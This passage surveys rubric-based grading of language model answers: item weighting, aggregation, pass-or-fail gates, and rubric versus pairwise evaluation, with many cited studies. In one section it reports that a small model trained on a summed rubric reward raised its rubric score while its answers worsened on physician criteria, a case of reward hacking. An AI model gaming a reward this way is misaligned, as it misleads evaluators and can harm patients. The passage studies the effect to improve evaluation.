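Weighted and unweighted totals rank answers almost identically when there are 20 items with moderate weights, even if the items correlate only slightly, but the rankings can differ a lot with the warfarin weights.

Recent experiments with language models mostly agree with the older work. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the items and verdicts fixed and changed only the rule for adding up the verdicts. Their basic rule weighted each item by an importance score from 1 to 5. With one grader, it picked the better of two answers 73.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% to 72.6% for three more elaborate rules. With another grader, the basic rule scored 73.0% and the others 71.3% to 73.3%. The researchers conclude that the design of the items matters more than the rule for adding up the verdicts.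 They didn't test equal weights, so their result shows only that refining a set of importance weights added little.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, tested equal weights against eight other methods on six sets of paired answers. All the methods used the same items and verdicts. Equal weights picked the better answer between 58.3% and 80.5% of the time, depending on the set. Asking GPT-4.1 to assign weights directly changed this by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points. The researchers' own method, based on comparing items in pairs, gained 1.3 to 4.2 points, though they chose its settings separately for each set, which may inflate the gain.

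Better items can improve accuracy much more than better weights. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose between answers to 350 difficult questions. It was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric, and 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the question alone. Accuracy with equal weights was 70.0% after the researchers showed the rubric writer sample answers, split broad items into narrower ones and removed bad items. The best weights added another 3.3 points, or about 12 questions.

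### When weights do matter

The classical argument concerns rankings of many answers by many positively correlated items. Weights have more influence when there are few items, when the items are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, or when one weight is far larger than the rest. Yang and colleagues give an example with all of these features. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing line. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher because it meets two items and the correct answer meets only one.

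The weights also matter when someone uses the score of a single answer. Two sets of weights may rank a thousand answers almost identically, yet one may give the warfarin answer 0.90 and the other 0.47. If a hospital accepts answers that score above 0.80, the choice of weights determines whether this one reaches a patient.

Rare failures need particular care because the calculation above assumed that all items vary equally. An item that nearly every answer passes has little effect on the overall ranking, even if its weight is large. If 99% of answers pass a ten-point safety item, its points have a standard deviation of 10 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 1. A two-point item that half the answers pass has about the same standard deviation (2 × √(0.5 × 0.5)). The one answer in a hundred that fails the safety item still loses ten points.

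Bad weights can do more damage in training than in a one-off comparison, because a model rewarded with the score learns to earn points wherever they are easiest to get. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with different item weights and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares their answers with a reference model's. For the smallest model, the length-adjusted win rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% with the pairwise weights. For the strongest of the three, the figures were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%.

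### Learning weights from comparisons and preferences

The method that Yang and colleagues developed asks a model for simple judgements instead of numbers:

1. Show the model the question and two items, and ask which item is more important. Repeat with the items in the opposite order, and count a changed choice as a tie.
2. Enter the result in a table of ratios. If the model prefers item A to item B, A gets a fixed ratio such as 2 against B, and B gets ½ against A. A tie gets 1.
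3. Find the weights that fit the table. These are its principal eigenvector, meaning the set of positive weights that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it.
4. If the choices contradict each other too much, for instance because the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, show it the earlier choices and reasons and have it compare every pair again.

Suppose the model ranks the ibuprofen warning above the paracetamol limit, and both above a clear heading. With a ratio of 2, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

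The model only ranks the items, and the evaluator chooses the ratio that sets how far apart their weights are. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same for ratios of 2 and above, which suggests that the order mattered more than the exact weights. The method needs two comparisons for every pair, or 380 for a rubric of 20 items. The researchers also caution that in fields such as healthcare, the model may not know enough to judge which item is more important.

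Another option is to learn weights from people's choices between whole answers. A standard model assumes that

probability of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(total of A − total of B))

where each total is the sum of the weights of the items that the answer meets. The evaluator then finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. If answers that meet the ibuprofen item beat otherwise equal answers 90% of the time, its weight is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If a heading wins 60% of the time, its weight is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4, about a fifth as much.

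Weights learned from readers' choices have a clear basis, but they reflect the readers' mistakes. If readers don't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, the model will learn a low weight for an item about that danger. The method also needs many choices involving the same item, but most HealthBench items apply to only one conversation.

### Weighting by the grader's confidence

An evaluator can also give less weight to verdicts that the grader is unsure about. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the grader about each item six times, wording the request differently each time. They take the majority answer as the verdict and use the share of yes votes to judge how firm it is.

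To turn that share into a weight, they use about 2,000 items with known correct verdicts. For each one, they measure the distance between the share of yes votes and the correct verdict, with yes as 1 and no as 0. A new item has no known verdict, so they measure its distance from the majority verdict instead. Its weight is

(1 + number of known items with at least this distance) / (1 + number of known items)

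A unanimous vote has a distance of 0, so its weight is always 1. If five of the six votes are yes, the distance is 1/6. If a quarter of the known items have a distance at least that large, the weight is about 0.25. Pan and colleagues then divide each weight by the sum of the weights for that answer.

In 15 combinations of grader and test set, the method picked the better answer 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Some of the gain comes from the majority vote. In the combination with the largest gain, accuracy was 62.5% with one request per item and equal weights, 68.2% with the majority vote and equal weights, and 75.9% with the full method.

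The calculation limits how often a correct verdict gets a very low weight, as long as the known items resemble the new ones. It does not limit how often a wrong verdict gets a high weight. A grader that has incorrectly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin may give the same wrong verdict six times, and that verdict will get full weight.

Confidence is also a poor guide to importance. Graders can easily agree on whether an answer has a heading but may waver on whether a vague warning about painkillers covers ibuprofen. The method would then give the heading more weight. The weights also depend on the verdicts, so they can differ between two answers to the same question. A vague answer may therefore lose less for a missing warning than one that clearly leaves it out.

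### Discounting items that overlap

If three items reward nearly the same thing, it gets three times the weight. An evaluator can remove exact duplicates by hand, but items may also overlap because answers that meet one usually meet the other. Shen and colleagues adjust for this overlap with a technique called whitening.

They start from the chance of choosing the wrong answer from a pair. Let w be the list of weights and μ the list of how strongly each item tends to favour the better answer. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table that shows how much each item's verdicts vary and how far each pair of items varies together. If every item favours the better answer on average and the errors have no extreme outliers, then

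chance of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−(wᵀμ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

The numerator contains the combined signal and the denominator the combined noise, which grows when items share their errors. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but finding μ requires a set of pairs in which the better answer is known. Whitening does without it:

1. Grade a collection of answers on every item.
2. Calculate Σ from the verdicts.
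3. Multiply the verdicts by Σ^(−1/2). This turns them into new variables that don't correlate and all have a variance of 1.
4. Give the new variables equal weights, on the assumption that none is known to carry more of the signal than another.
5. Translate back to the original items. Their weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones.

Suppose a rubric has three items, each with a variance of 1. "Advises against ibuprofen" and "tells the patient which painkillers to avoid" have a correlation of 0.8, and "has a clear heading" is uncorrelated with both. Each painkiller item gets a weight of 1/√(1 + 0.8), or 0.75, and the heading item gets 1. The two painkiller items together have 60% of the total weight, compared with 67% under equal weights.

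Whitening removes only part of the double counting. If the two painkiller items were almost perfectly correlated, each would still get a weight of about 0.71, so the pair would count as about 1.41 items instead of one. Weights proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, which are best if all the original items are equally informative, would give the pair a total weight of about 1.

The example also shows a risk of whitening, which raised the heading's share from 33% to 40% because the heading is uncorrelated with the other items. Whitening relies on correlation, so it discounts two separate requirements that good doctors usually both meet as much as it discounts two wordings of one requirement.

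Without further assumptions, the method also needs more sample answers than rubric items, because otherwise Σ has no inverse and Σ^(−1/2) can't be calculated. Shen and colleagues generated eight sample answers per question, but their rubrics grew to about 20 items, which would require at least 21 answers.

In their own tests, with two graders and two sets of answer pairs, whitening beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points and model-assigned weights by 0.9 to 1.3. Yang and colleagues found that it beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points on their six sets. When Qian and colleagues compared it with their importance weights, it was 1.0 point worse with one grader and 0.3 points better with the other. Whitening therefore improves modestly on equal weights, but it is uncertain whether it beats a reasonable set of importance weights.

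### Averaging by answer or by claim

Evaluators usually want one score for a whole group of answers, and there are two common ways to calculate it. Suppose one answer gets 2 of 2 claims right and another gets 10 of 20. Averaging by answer gives (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%. Averaging by claim pools the claims from both answers and gives 12/22, or about 55%.

Averaging by answer estimates how accurate a typical answer is. Averaging by claim estimates how likely a claim is to be true if someone picks it at random from all the answers. Long answers count for more in the pooled figure, which can reverse a comparison when one group writes more than the other. Imagine that people answer an easy and a hard question, with or without an AI model's help:

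| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 2 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |
| Hard question | 1 of 2 right | 11 of 20 right |
| Average by answer | 75% | 77.5% |
| Average by claim | 75% | 59% |

The group with AI did as well on the easy question and slightly better on the hard one. Averaging by claim still puts it 16 points behind, because most of its claims are about the hard question. Averaging by answer avoids this but is sensitive to very short answers, where one wrong claim out of two lowers the answer's score by 50 points.

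FActScore and LiveMedBench both score each answer and then average those scores. With rubrics, pooling the items from all questions instead would give more weight to questions with more items. The tasks in DRACO have between 16 and 77 items, so pooling would give the longest rubric almost five times the influence of the shortest. Shen and colleagues average by answer so that each question counts equally.

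With penalties, the evaluator must also decide when to replace negative scores with zero. Suppose one answer scores −1.0 and another scores 0.8. Yan and colleagues replace negative scores before averaging, which would give an average of 0.40. When Shen and colleagues use HealthBench, they replace only a negative final average, so these two answers would give (−1.0 + 0.8) / 2 = −0.1, which becomes 0. Averaging first lets a very bad answer cancel out credit from good answers to other questions, whereas replacing negative scores first makes it count the same as a blank one.

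## How an answer can pass most items and still be wrong

In an additive score, each item is worth a fixed number of points regardless of the other items, so no choice of weights can express the many requirements in which one item's value depends on another. For example, a dose limit is correct only if the tablet strength and the number of tablets are both right, and a partial explanation deserves credit only if the full one is missing.

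### Why no weights will do

Take a rubric with two items, "gives the right tablet strength" and "gives the right number of tablets". An answer that meets both should score 1. An answer that meets only one should score 0, because the right number of double-strength tablets is still twice the dose. An answer that meets neither should also score 0. Write the additive score with weights w₁ and w₂, and allow a fixed starting amount c:

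score = c + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂

- Neither item met: c = 0.
- Only the strength right: c + w₁ = 0, so w₁ = 0.
- Only the number right: c + w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0.
- Both right: c + w₁ + w₂ = 0, when it should be 1.

Negative weights don't help. Any additive score obeys the equation

score(both) + score(neither) = score(first only) + score(second only)

because both sides contain the same terms. The dose rule needs 1 + 0 on the left and 0 + 0 on the right. The rule for explanations fails too. If a full explanation earns 1 with or without the partial one, and a partial one alone earns 0.5, the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 0.5.

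A pass mark on the total can enforce the dose rule. With one point per item and a pass mark of two, only answers that meet both items pass. In a longer rubric, this works if each essential item is worth more than all the inessential ones together. But a pass mark can't enforce a rule of "either, but not both". Suppose a patient may take either of two medicines but not both. An answer that recommends neither must fail, so the pass mark t is above zero. An answer that recommends only one must pass, so each recommendation is worth at least t. An answer that dangerously recommends both therefore scores at least 2t and also passes.

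Multiplying the two verdicts works for the dose, since v₁v₂ is 1 only if both verdicts are 1. Merging the two items into one also works, but the evaluator then can't tell which half was wrong.

### True claims about the wrong person

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They asked language models to write a biography for each name, based on five retrieved passages that could come from different people's articles. A Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was a man from American football. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%. A biography of John Hemming that combined three men also scored 100%.

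Their repair, D-FActScore, adds two steps between splitting and checking:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Group the claims that a reader without other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the Wikipedia article that best matches each group.
4. Check every claim in the group against that article alone.

The score is still the share of claims that pass, but the verdict on a claim now depends on the claims around it. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

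| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see, per text | People actually described, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the original measure but lower on the new one. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which is enough to pass a claim-by-claim check, but Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name.

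An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but scored them up to 8 points too high. Its scores for individual biographies had a correlation of 0.75 with the human scores. Even the repaired measure can score a wrong answer too high. It still gives the Hemming biography 71%, although the man described never existed.

### True events in a misleading order

A text can also mislead about one person by telling events out of order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike was violent, they broke up, and Amy later went out with John. If a text mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

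The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 such cases, built from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events and wrote new versions with the events in a different order. A useful measure should score the correct summary higher than a reordered one. FActScore did so in 50.45% of pairs, which is about chance. GPT-4o mini did so in 64.23% when it judged the whole text at once. A stronger grader would help FActScore little here, because the individual claims it checks are true.

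The researchers' alternative, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks the order of the events:

score = α × (share of events that are true) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are true)

Here α is the proportion of claims that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A text with five true events and five true descriptions gets 0.75 instead of 1.00 if half of the event pairs are reversed. DoveScore was right in 65.25% of pairs, only a percentage point better than judging the whole text. When the reordering was slight, it was no better (57.9% against 58.6%).

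### An error that should decide the result

Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts. Its entrance exam includes a written judgment, for which a candidate needs at least 50 of 100 points and no "cardinal" error, meaning one serious enough to fail the judgment by itself. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the 2025 exam, and the official committee failed them all. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis and had it mark the same judgments. Each cell shows the committee's points first and GPT-4o's second:

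| Criterion | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30 points) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Everything else (40) | 32 / 33 | 22 / 35 | 4 / 32 |
| Total | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

For GPT-4.1, almost all of the gap comes from the law and the facts. The committee found that its judgment dealt with a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist, and Bielik's was dated before the appeal it was deciding.

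All three judgments would have failed on the committee's points alone, so the problem was partly that the grader's verdicts on individual items were wrong, and not only that the sum hid a fatal error. With GPT-4o's marks, only the rule on cardinal errors could have stopped the judgments from passing, and as Nagl points out, nobody tested whether it would have. A grader that gives 28 points for legal provisions where the committee gives none could easily miss the fatal errors as well. The study covers only three judgments from a single exam.

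*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gives a clearer example of how meeting some items can hide a serious failure on another. Its 223 professional tasks have 15 items each, five of them mandatory. Answers that failed a mandatory item still met about half of the other items. One task asks for an improvement plan for a disruptive engineer who has already sued a former employer. If even one goal in the plan depends on his colleagues' cooperation, he can blame them in court for missing it, which compromises the whole plan however sensible the rest is.

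### A warning that isn't there

Claim extraction takes its claims from the answer, so it can't detect a missing warning. A rubric can include an item for the warning, but leaving the warning out may barely lower the total score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how rubric scores changed when a model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points on average. Naming something from the rubric without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Paraphrasing, which should have made no difference, changed the score by about one point, so the drop from deleting the recommendation was no larger than the noise.

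The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the summed rubric score as its reward. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

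DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than a physician, gave the verdicts on both sets of criteria. But two models that compared medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. Training magnifies the problem because it reinforces whatever earns points easily, so the fall is probably larger than what an evaluator would see in answers from a model that had never trained on the rubric.

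### Steps that don't support the conclusion

Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't explain the other, and D-FActScore doesn't test such links. The Polish committee found the same fault in whole judgments. The judgment Claude wrote reached a largely correct result through contradictory reasoning, and the ruling in Bielik's didn't match its justification.

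One response is to score the intermediate conclusions and the final answer separately. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a set of 102 research questions, reports three scores: the share of intermediate conclusions that are right, the share of final answers that are right, and a strict accuracy that counts an answer only if its final answer and every intermediate conclusion are right. An answer with nine of ten intermediate conclusions right and a wrong final answer gets 0.90 on the first score and 0 on the other two.

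A list of correct steps followed by a correct result can still be a bad argument. To catch this, the rubric needs items about how the steps connect, such as "explains why the higher bleeding risk rules out ibuprofen". Maloo reports that 15% of KWBench's mandatory items require such an explanation.

### Pass-or-fail conditions

The most direct repair is a gate, a condition that an answer must meet before it can earn any points. In KWBench, an answer that fails any mandatory item scores 0. Otherwise

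score = 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of "good-to-have" items met) + 0.25 × (share of "ideal" items met)

The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks. Its passing answers averaged 82.6%, about the same as those of the other leading models. An additive score would have obscured the main difference between the models, which was how often their answers showed any understanding of the problem.

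A gate makes the score of a single answer much less reliable. With 15 equally weighted items and no gate, one wrong verdict changes the score by 0.07. With a gate, one wrong verdict on a mandatory item can lower a good answer's score from 0.83 to 0. If a grader passes 95% of met items and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all five mandatory items passes the gate only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the grader also wrongly passes 20% of unmet items, an answer that fails exactly one mandatory item passes the gate 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.95⁴).

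Averages over many tasks are steadier than the score for a single answer. KWBench's best and worst runs for a model typically differed by 1 to 3 points. But averaging doesn't remove the bias from a grader that is consistently too strict, because every extra mandatory item is another chance for a good answer to fail. Before using a gated score to accept or reject one answer, an evaluator should have a person check the verdicts on the mandatory items.

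Gates are safest when software can test the condition. In a machining task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the score is 0 if the cutting tool collides with anything or gouges the part, however closely the simulated part matches the design.

Some gates allow for borderline verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the score to 0 if an answer fails one essential item or only partly meets two. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, has a gate for the core conclusion in some of its tasks. It ranks models mainly by the weighted share of items they meet, and it also reports the share of answers that meet every item, to show how many a professional could use unchanged.

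Failing any answer that reaches the wrong conclusion catches errors that a list of steps misses, but the evaluator must be able to defend one conclusion as correct. In a law exam with several defensible results, this rule would fail good answers unless it tested the argument instead.

Someone also has to decide which errors are fatal. Nagl reports that law examiners disagree about this, and that the literature recommends defining fatal errors on the grading sheet in advance. In KWBench, at least three language models drafted each rubric and Maloo made the final selection, so the choice of gates depends largely on one person's judgement.

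### Items that depend on each other

A gentler option is to group related items and give a group its points only if the answer meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried this with the same medical items and compared it with other ways of turning them into a reward. The ranges show the variation over three training runs:

| Reward used in training | Score on physician criteria | Score on case-specific items |
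|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate items | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 |
| Same list, graded as a whole | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights didn't help (25.3). Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, but the results varied more between runs. Partial credit within the rewritten groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3), so the strict rule may matter less than judging related items together. Putting everything in one group did just as well on the physician criteria (36.9) but slightly worse on the case-specific items (33.5). The training signal was probably weaker, since in about two thirds of the batches of sampled answers every answer received the same reward. None of these changes restored the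 model's original performance. The groups' points are still added together, so a high score in one group can offset a low score in another.

Arranging items in a tree doesn't solve the problem if each branch averages the items below it, because an average of averages is still a weighted sum. Qian and colleagues found no consistent gain from more elaborate rules, including a hierarchy, although a single fatal error may seldom decide which of two answers is better.

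Other items apply only under certain conditions. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) scores financial spreadsheets on 129 items, of which 36 apply only to some tasks. When an item doesn't apply, its weight is divided among the other items in its category. If a category worth 10% has five equal items and two don't apply, each remaining item rises from 2% to 3.3%, so the same mistake takes two thirds more off the score. This is harmless when comparing answers to one task, because the same items apply to all of them, but it complicates comparisons between tasks.

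A scorer can also give a step credit only if the earlier steps it relies on are right. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) scored the same answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash in three ways. The answers averaged 7.19 when every step counted separately, 5.03 when a step depended only on its actual prerequisites, and 4.29 when each step depended on the one before. The third method is too harsh because a mistake in an early assumption cancels credit for unrelated work, such as reading dimensions off a diagram.

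A wrong verdict on one step also affects the steps that depend on it. If a grader passes 95% of correct steps, a perfect four-step answer averages 0.95 when the steps are scored separately and 0.88 when each step depends on the one before it. The rule also lowers the score for errors that follow from earlier ones, so it is better suited to advice that people will act on than to exams.

*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) sets out such dependencies in a graph before anyone reads an answer. A language model judges the items, and the graph determines which items count and how they combine. The model can't misapply these rules, but if it misjudges an item that controls others, the answer will still be scored along the wrong branch of the graph.

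### An overall mark and a view of the whole answer

An evaluator can also reserve some points for the answer as a whole. Some German law examiners set aside points for their overall impression. Nagl rejects this practice because nobody can check how the examiners award these points, and because it reintroduces the variation between examiners that a grading sheet is meant to remove. He proposes tying every point to a step of the expected solution, but allows a small overall component, such as a tenth of the points, if the examiner gives a written reason.

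If a component is worth 10 of an exam's 100 points, graders who disagree completely about it can change the total by at most 10. The component can therefore lower an inflated score by only that much. Losing all 10 points would still have left the Polish judgments with 75 to 80 under GPT-4o's marking, well above the pass mark.

Checking each claim in the context of the full answer also helps a grader tell whether the answer endorses that claim. An answer might state that some people think ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and then explain why they are wrong. A splitter could extract the mistaken belief as a separate claim. Wu and colleagues give their grader the complete answer and tell it to distinguish endorsing a claim from quoting and rejecting it. They also send all the items in one request, so one verdict may influence the next. Maloo's grader avoids this because it gets the full answer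 but only one item at a time.

Another approach keeps the context with each claim. *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to claims, so a footballer's trophy stays linked to the club he won it with. But this can inflate the count. When a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians is split into claims, the fact that he played for Corinthians appears twice unless the evaluator removes the repeat.

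A grader who sees the whole answer also sees how well written it is. The judgments looked legally sound to the Polish committee at first, and it found the faults in the reasoning only when it read more closely.

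## What comparisons with whole-answer grading have found

An answer with a fatal error can still get a high additive score, but a grader who reads the whole answer can also miss the error. Researchers have to grade answers both ways to find out which method does better.

A fair comparison changes only the grading method. Graders using each method must score the same answers and be equally skilled. They also need equal knowledge of what a good answer contains, because a rubric reveals part of the solution. The researchers then need an outside criterion for judging which grades are better. If that criterion is an expert's overall impression or rubric total, it favors the method it resembles.

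*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses several substitutes for a neutral criterion. Researchers can measure how well graders agree, but the graders may all be reacting to length or style. A real outcome, such as which side won in court, is also a poor guide, because a good brief can lose when the facts are bad. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore produced answers of different quality on purpose and tested which method recovered the intended order.

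### Legal work at three quality levels

The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and resemble work at large commercial law firms, such as outlining a reply brief or drafting a closing checklist. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers, with instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one from each level, and either scored them against a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. Each lawyer switched methods from one task to the next.

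Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements on each task into a ranking of the three levels and calculated its Spearman correlation with the intended order. They also measured how often a single judgement favoured the answer from the higher level, counting ties in rubric scores as half. GPT-5.4 then graded the same answers.

| Grader and method | Correlation with the intended order | Single judgements in the intended order |
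|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, pairwise | 0.908 | 66.9% |
| Lawyers, rubric | 0.150 | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4, pairwise | 0.421 | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric | −0.250 | 42.7% |

GPT-5.4's rankings also matched the lawyers' own rankings better with pairwise comparison (0.375) than with the rubric (0.200).

The correlations make the gap between the methods look larger than it is for a single grader. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If 17 independent judgements are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling therefore turns a modest individual advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. Pooling rubric scores can't do the same if the rubric measures something other than the intended difference, because the average then converges on the order the rubric produces, not the intended one. With only one lawyer per answer, an evaluator should expect results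 closer to the last column.

Pairwise comparison was also faster per judgement, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score. The three answers here form three pairs, so both methods needed three judgements. With twenty answers there are 190 pairs, and comparing them all at these speeds would take about six hours, while scoring each answer once would take about an hour and a half. Evaluators with many answers usually compare only some of the pairs.

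The rubrics did badly partly because most of their items didn't distinguish between levels of answer quality. In item-by-item comparisons, excellent and intermediate answers got the same points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer got more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%.

Penalties also made GPT-5.4 worse at distinguishing the excellent level from the intermediate one. From intermediate to excellent, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the points it deducted rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the net score fell slightly. Without the deductions, it ranked the excellent level higher on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the lawyers' deductions raised their figure only from 57% to 63%.

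### What the lawyers may have been rewarding

In 99.3% of the pairs, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one. To test whether length mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the new ones. They preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time in the original pairs and 43.7% of the time in the new ones.

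A simple model separates the effect of length from everything else. Let q be the advantage that the excellent answer has for other reasons, and l the advantage that an answer gets from being longer, both in percentage points:

before the rewrite: 50 + q + l = 70.3

after the rewrite: 50 + q − l = 43.7

Subtracting the equations gives l = 13.3, and adding them gives q = 7.0. If the answers were equally long, the lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time. The model assumes that rewriting changed only length, which is doubtful, because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis. The lawyers also didn't score the rewritten answers with the rubrics, so nobody knows how length would have affected those scores.

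Nagl also objects that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference rubrics capture well. His second objection is that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. The researchers partly addressed the first objection by generating answers strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 still recovered the intended order more often with pairwise comparison (58%) than with the rubric (45%), but no lawyers graded these answers.

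The "excellent" answers also may not have been better legal work. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience preferred the higher-level answer in only 55.7% of pairs, although there were only seven of these lawyers. The experiment shows that pairwise comparison can detect what Claude changes when told to do better, but it is weaker evidence that the method identifies the answer a client should want.

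### Grading law exams with the professor's rubric

Real student answers gave a different result. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) used final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations from leading American law schools. According to Nagl, GPT-5 graded 205 scripts, and its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a short instruction and at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric. Neither scoring each part of the rubric separately nor comparing scripts in pairs improved on this.

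The rubric helped by showing the model what the professor wanted, however the model used it. This may explain much of the difference from the JudgmentBench results. Students differ in which legal issues they spot, and a professor's rubric can list those issues. Claude's answers to a legal task may all have covered the main issues and differed more in depth and length.

However, the professors' grades reflect their own approaches to grading rather than a neutral standard. Eric Posner, who co-wrote the study, explains in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that a more structured rubric brings the model closer to a particular professor's approach. He also thinks that an exam script probably has a range of reasonable grades. A correlation of 0.93 therefore shows that the model can reproduce one professor's standard, but another professor might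 grade the same scripts differently. A professor regraded only one question, and the two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, but the difference was not significant.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested which part of the grading material matters most. Six configurations of two AI models graded answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. When they had the official answer and detailed criteria, the intraclass correlation of their grades, which measures how well they agreed, was 0.880. Without the criteria, it was almost the same, at 0.888. Without the official answer as well, it fell to 0.628 and the grades became more generous. No people graded these answers, so the figures don't show whether the grades were right. But they suggest that a grader with a good reference answer may not need a list of criteria to give consistent overall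 grades.

### The same checks as a list and as a paragraph

The most direct test of format kept the requirements the same and changed only their presentation. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) invented 12 cloud computing systems with known security weaknesses. They graded 24 correct reports on these systems and 48 reports with one planted flaw each, such as a missing or invented weakness. Because they knew which reports were flawed, they could check the grades without relying on anyone's opinion of the reports.

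For each system, the researchers wrote six checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied them either as a list of yes-or-no questions, where a report had to pass all six, or as a single paragraph for judging the whole report. In another condition, it gave an overall verdict without any checks.

| Instructions | Correct reports passed | Reports with a missing weakness passed |
|---|---|---|
| Six checks as a list | 95.8% | 0% |
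| Six checks as a paragraph | 97.9% | 0% |
| No checks | 100% | 100% |

On the 24 correct reports, which Sonnet graded twice, the list and the paragraph differed by a single verdict. Both versions caught every other planted flaw. Without the checks, Sonnet was not told to look for omissions and missed all of them. Two other Claude models missed 75% and 83% of the omissions.

The checks had an advantage because the researchers wrote them with the planted weaknesses in mind. When another model wrote 12 checks per system from the inventory alone, they were far too strict. Only 4.2% of correct reports passed, mostly because the checks required content that the task hadn't asked for, such as advice on repairs. The pass rate was the same whether the checks were presented as a list or as a paragraph.

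Format did matter on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries that people had checked against source texts. Sonnet passed 41.2% of the faithful texts when it used ten general checks written as a list, and 75.0% when they were written as a paragraph. A single doubtful inference was enough to fail a text with the list, while a model reading the paragraph could treat the same inference as minor. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the verdicts combine. An additive score would have reduced the difference.

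### When separate criteria lower agreement with people

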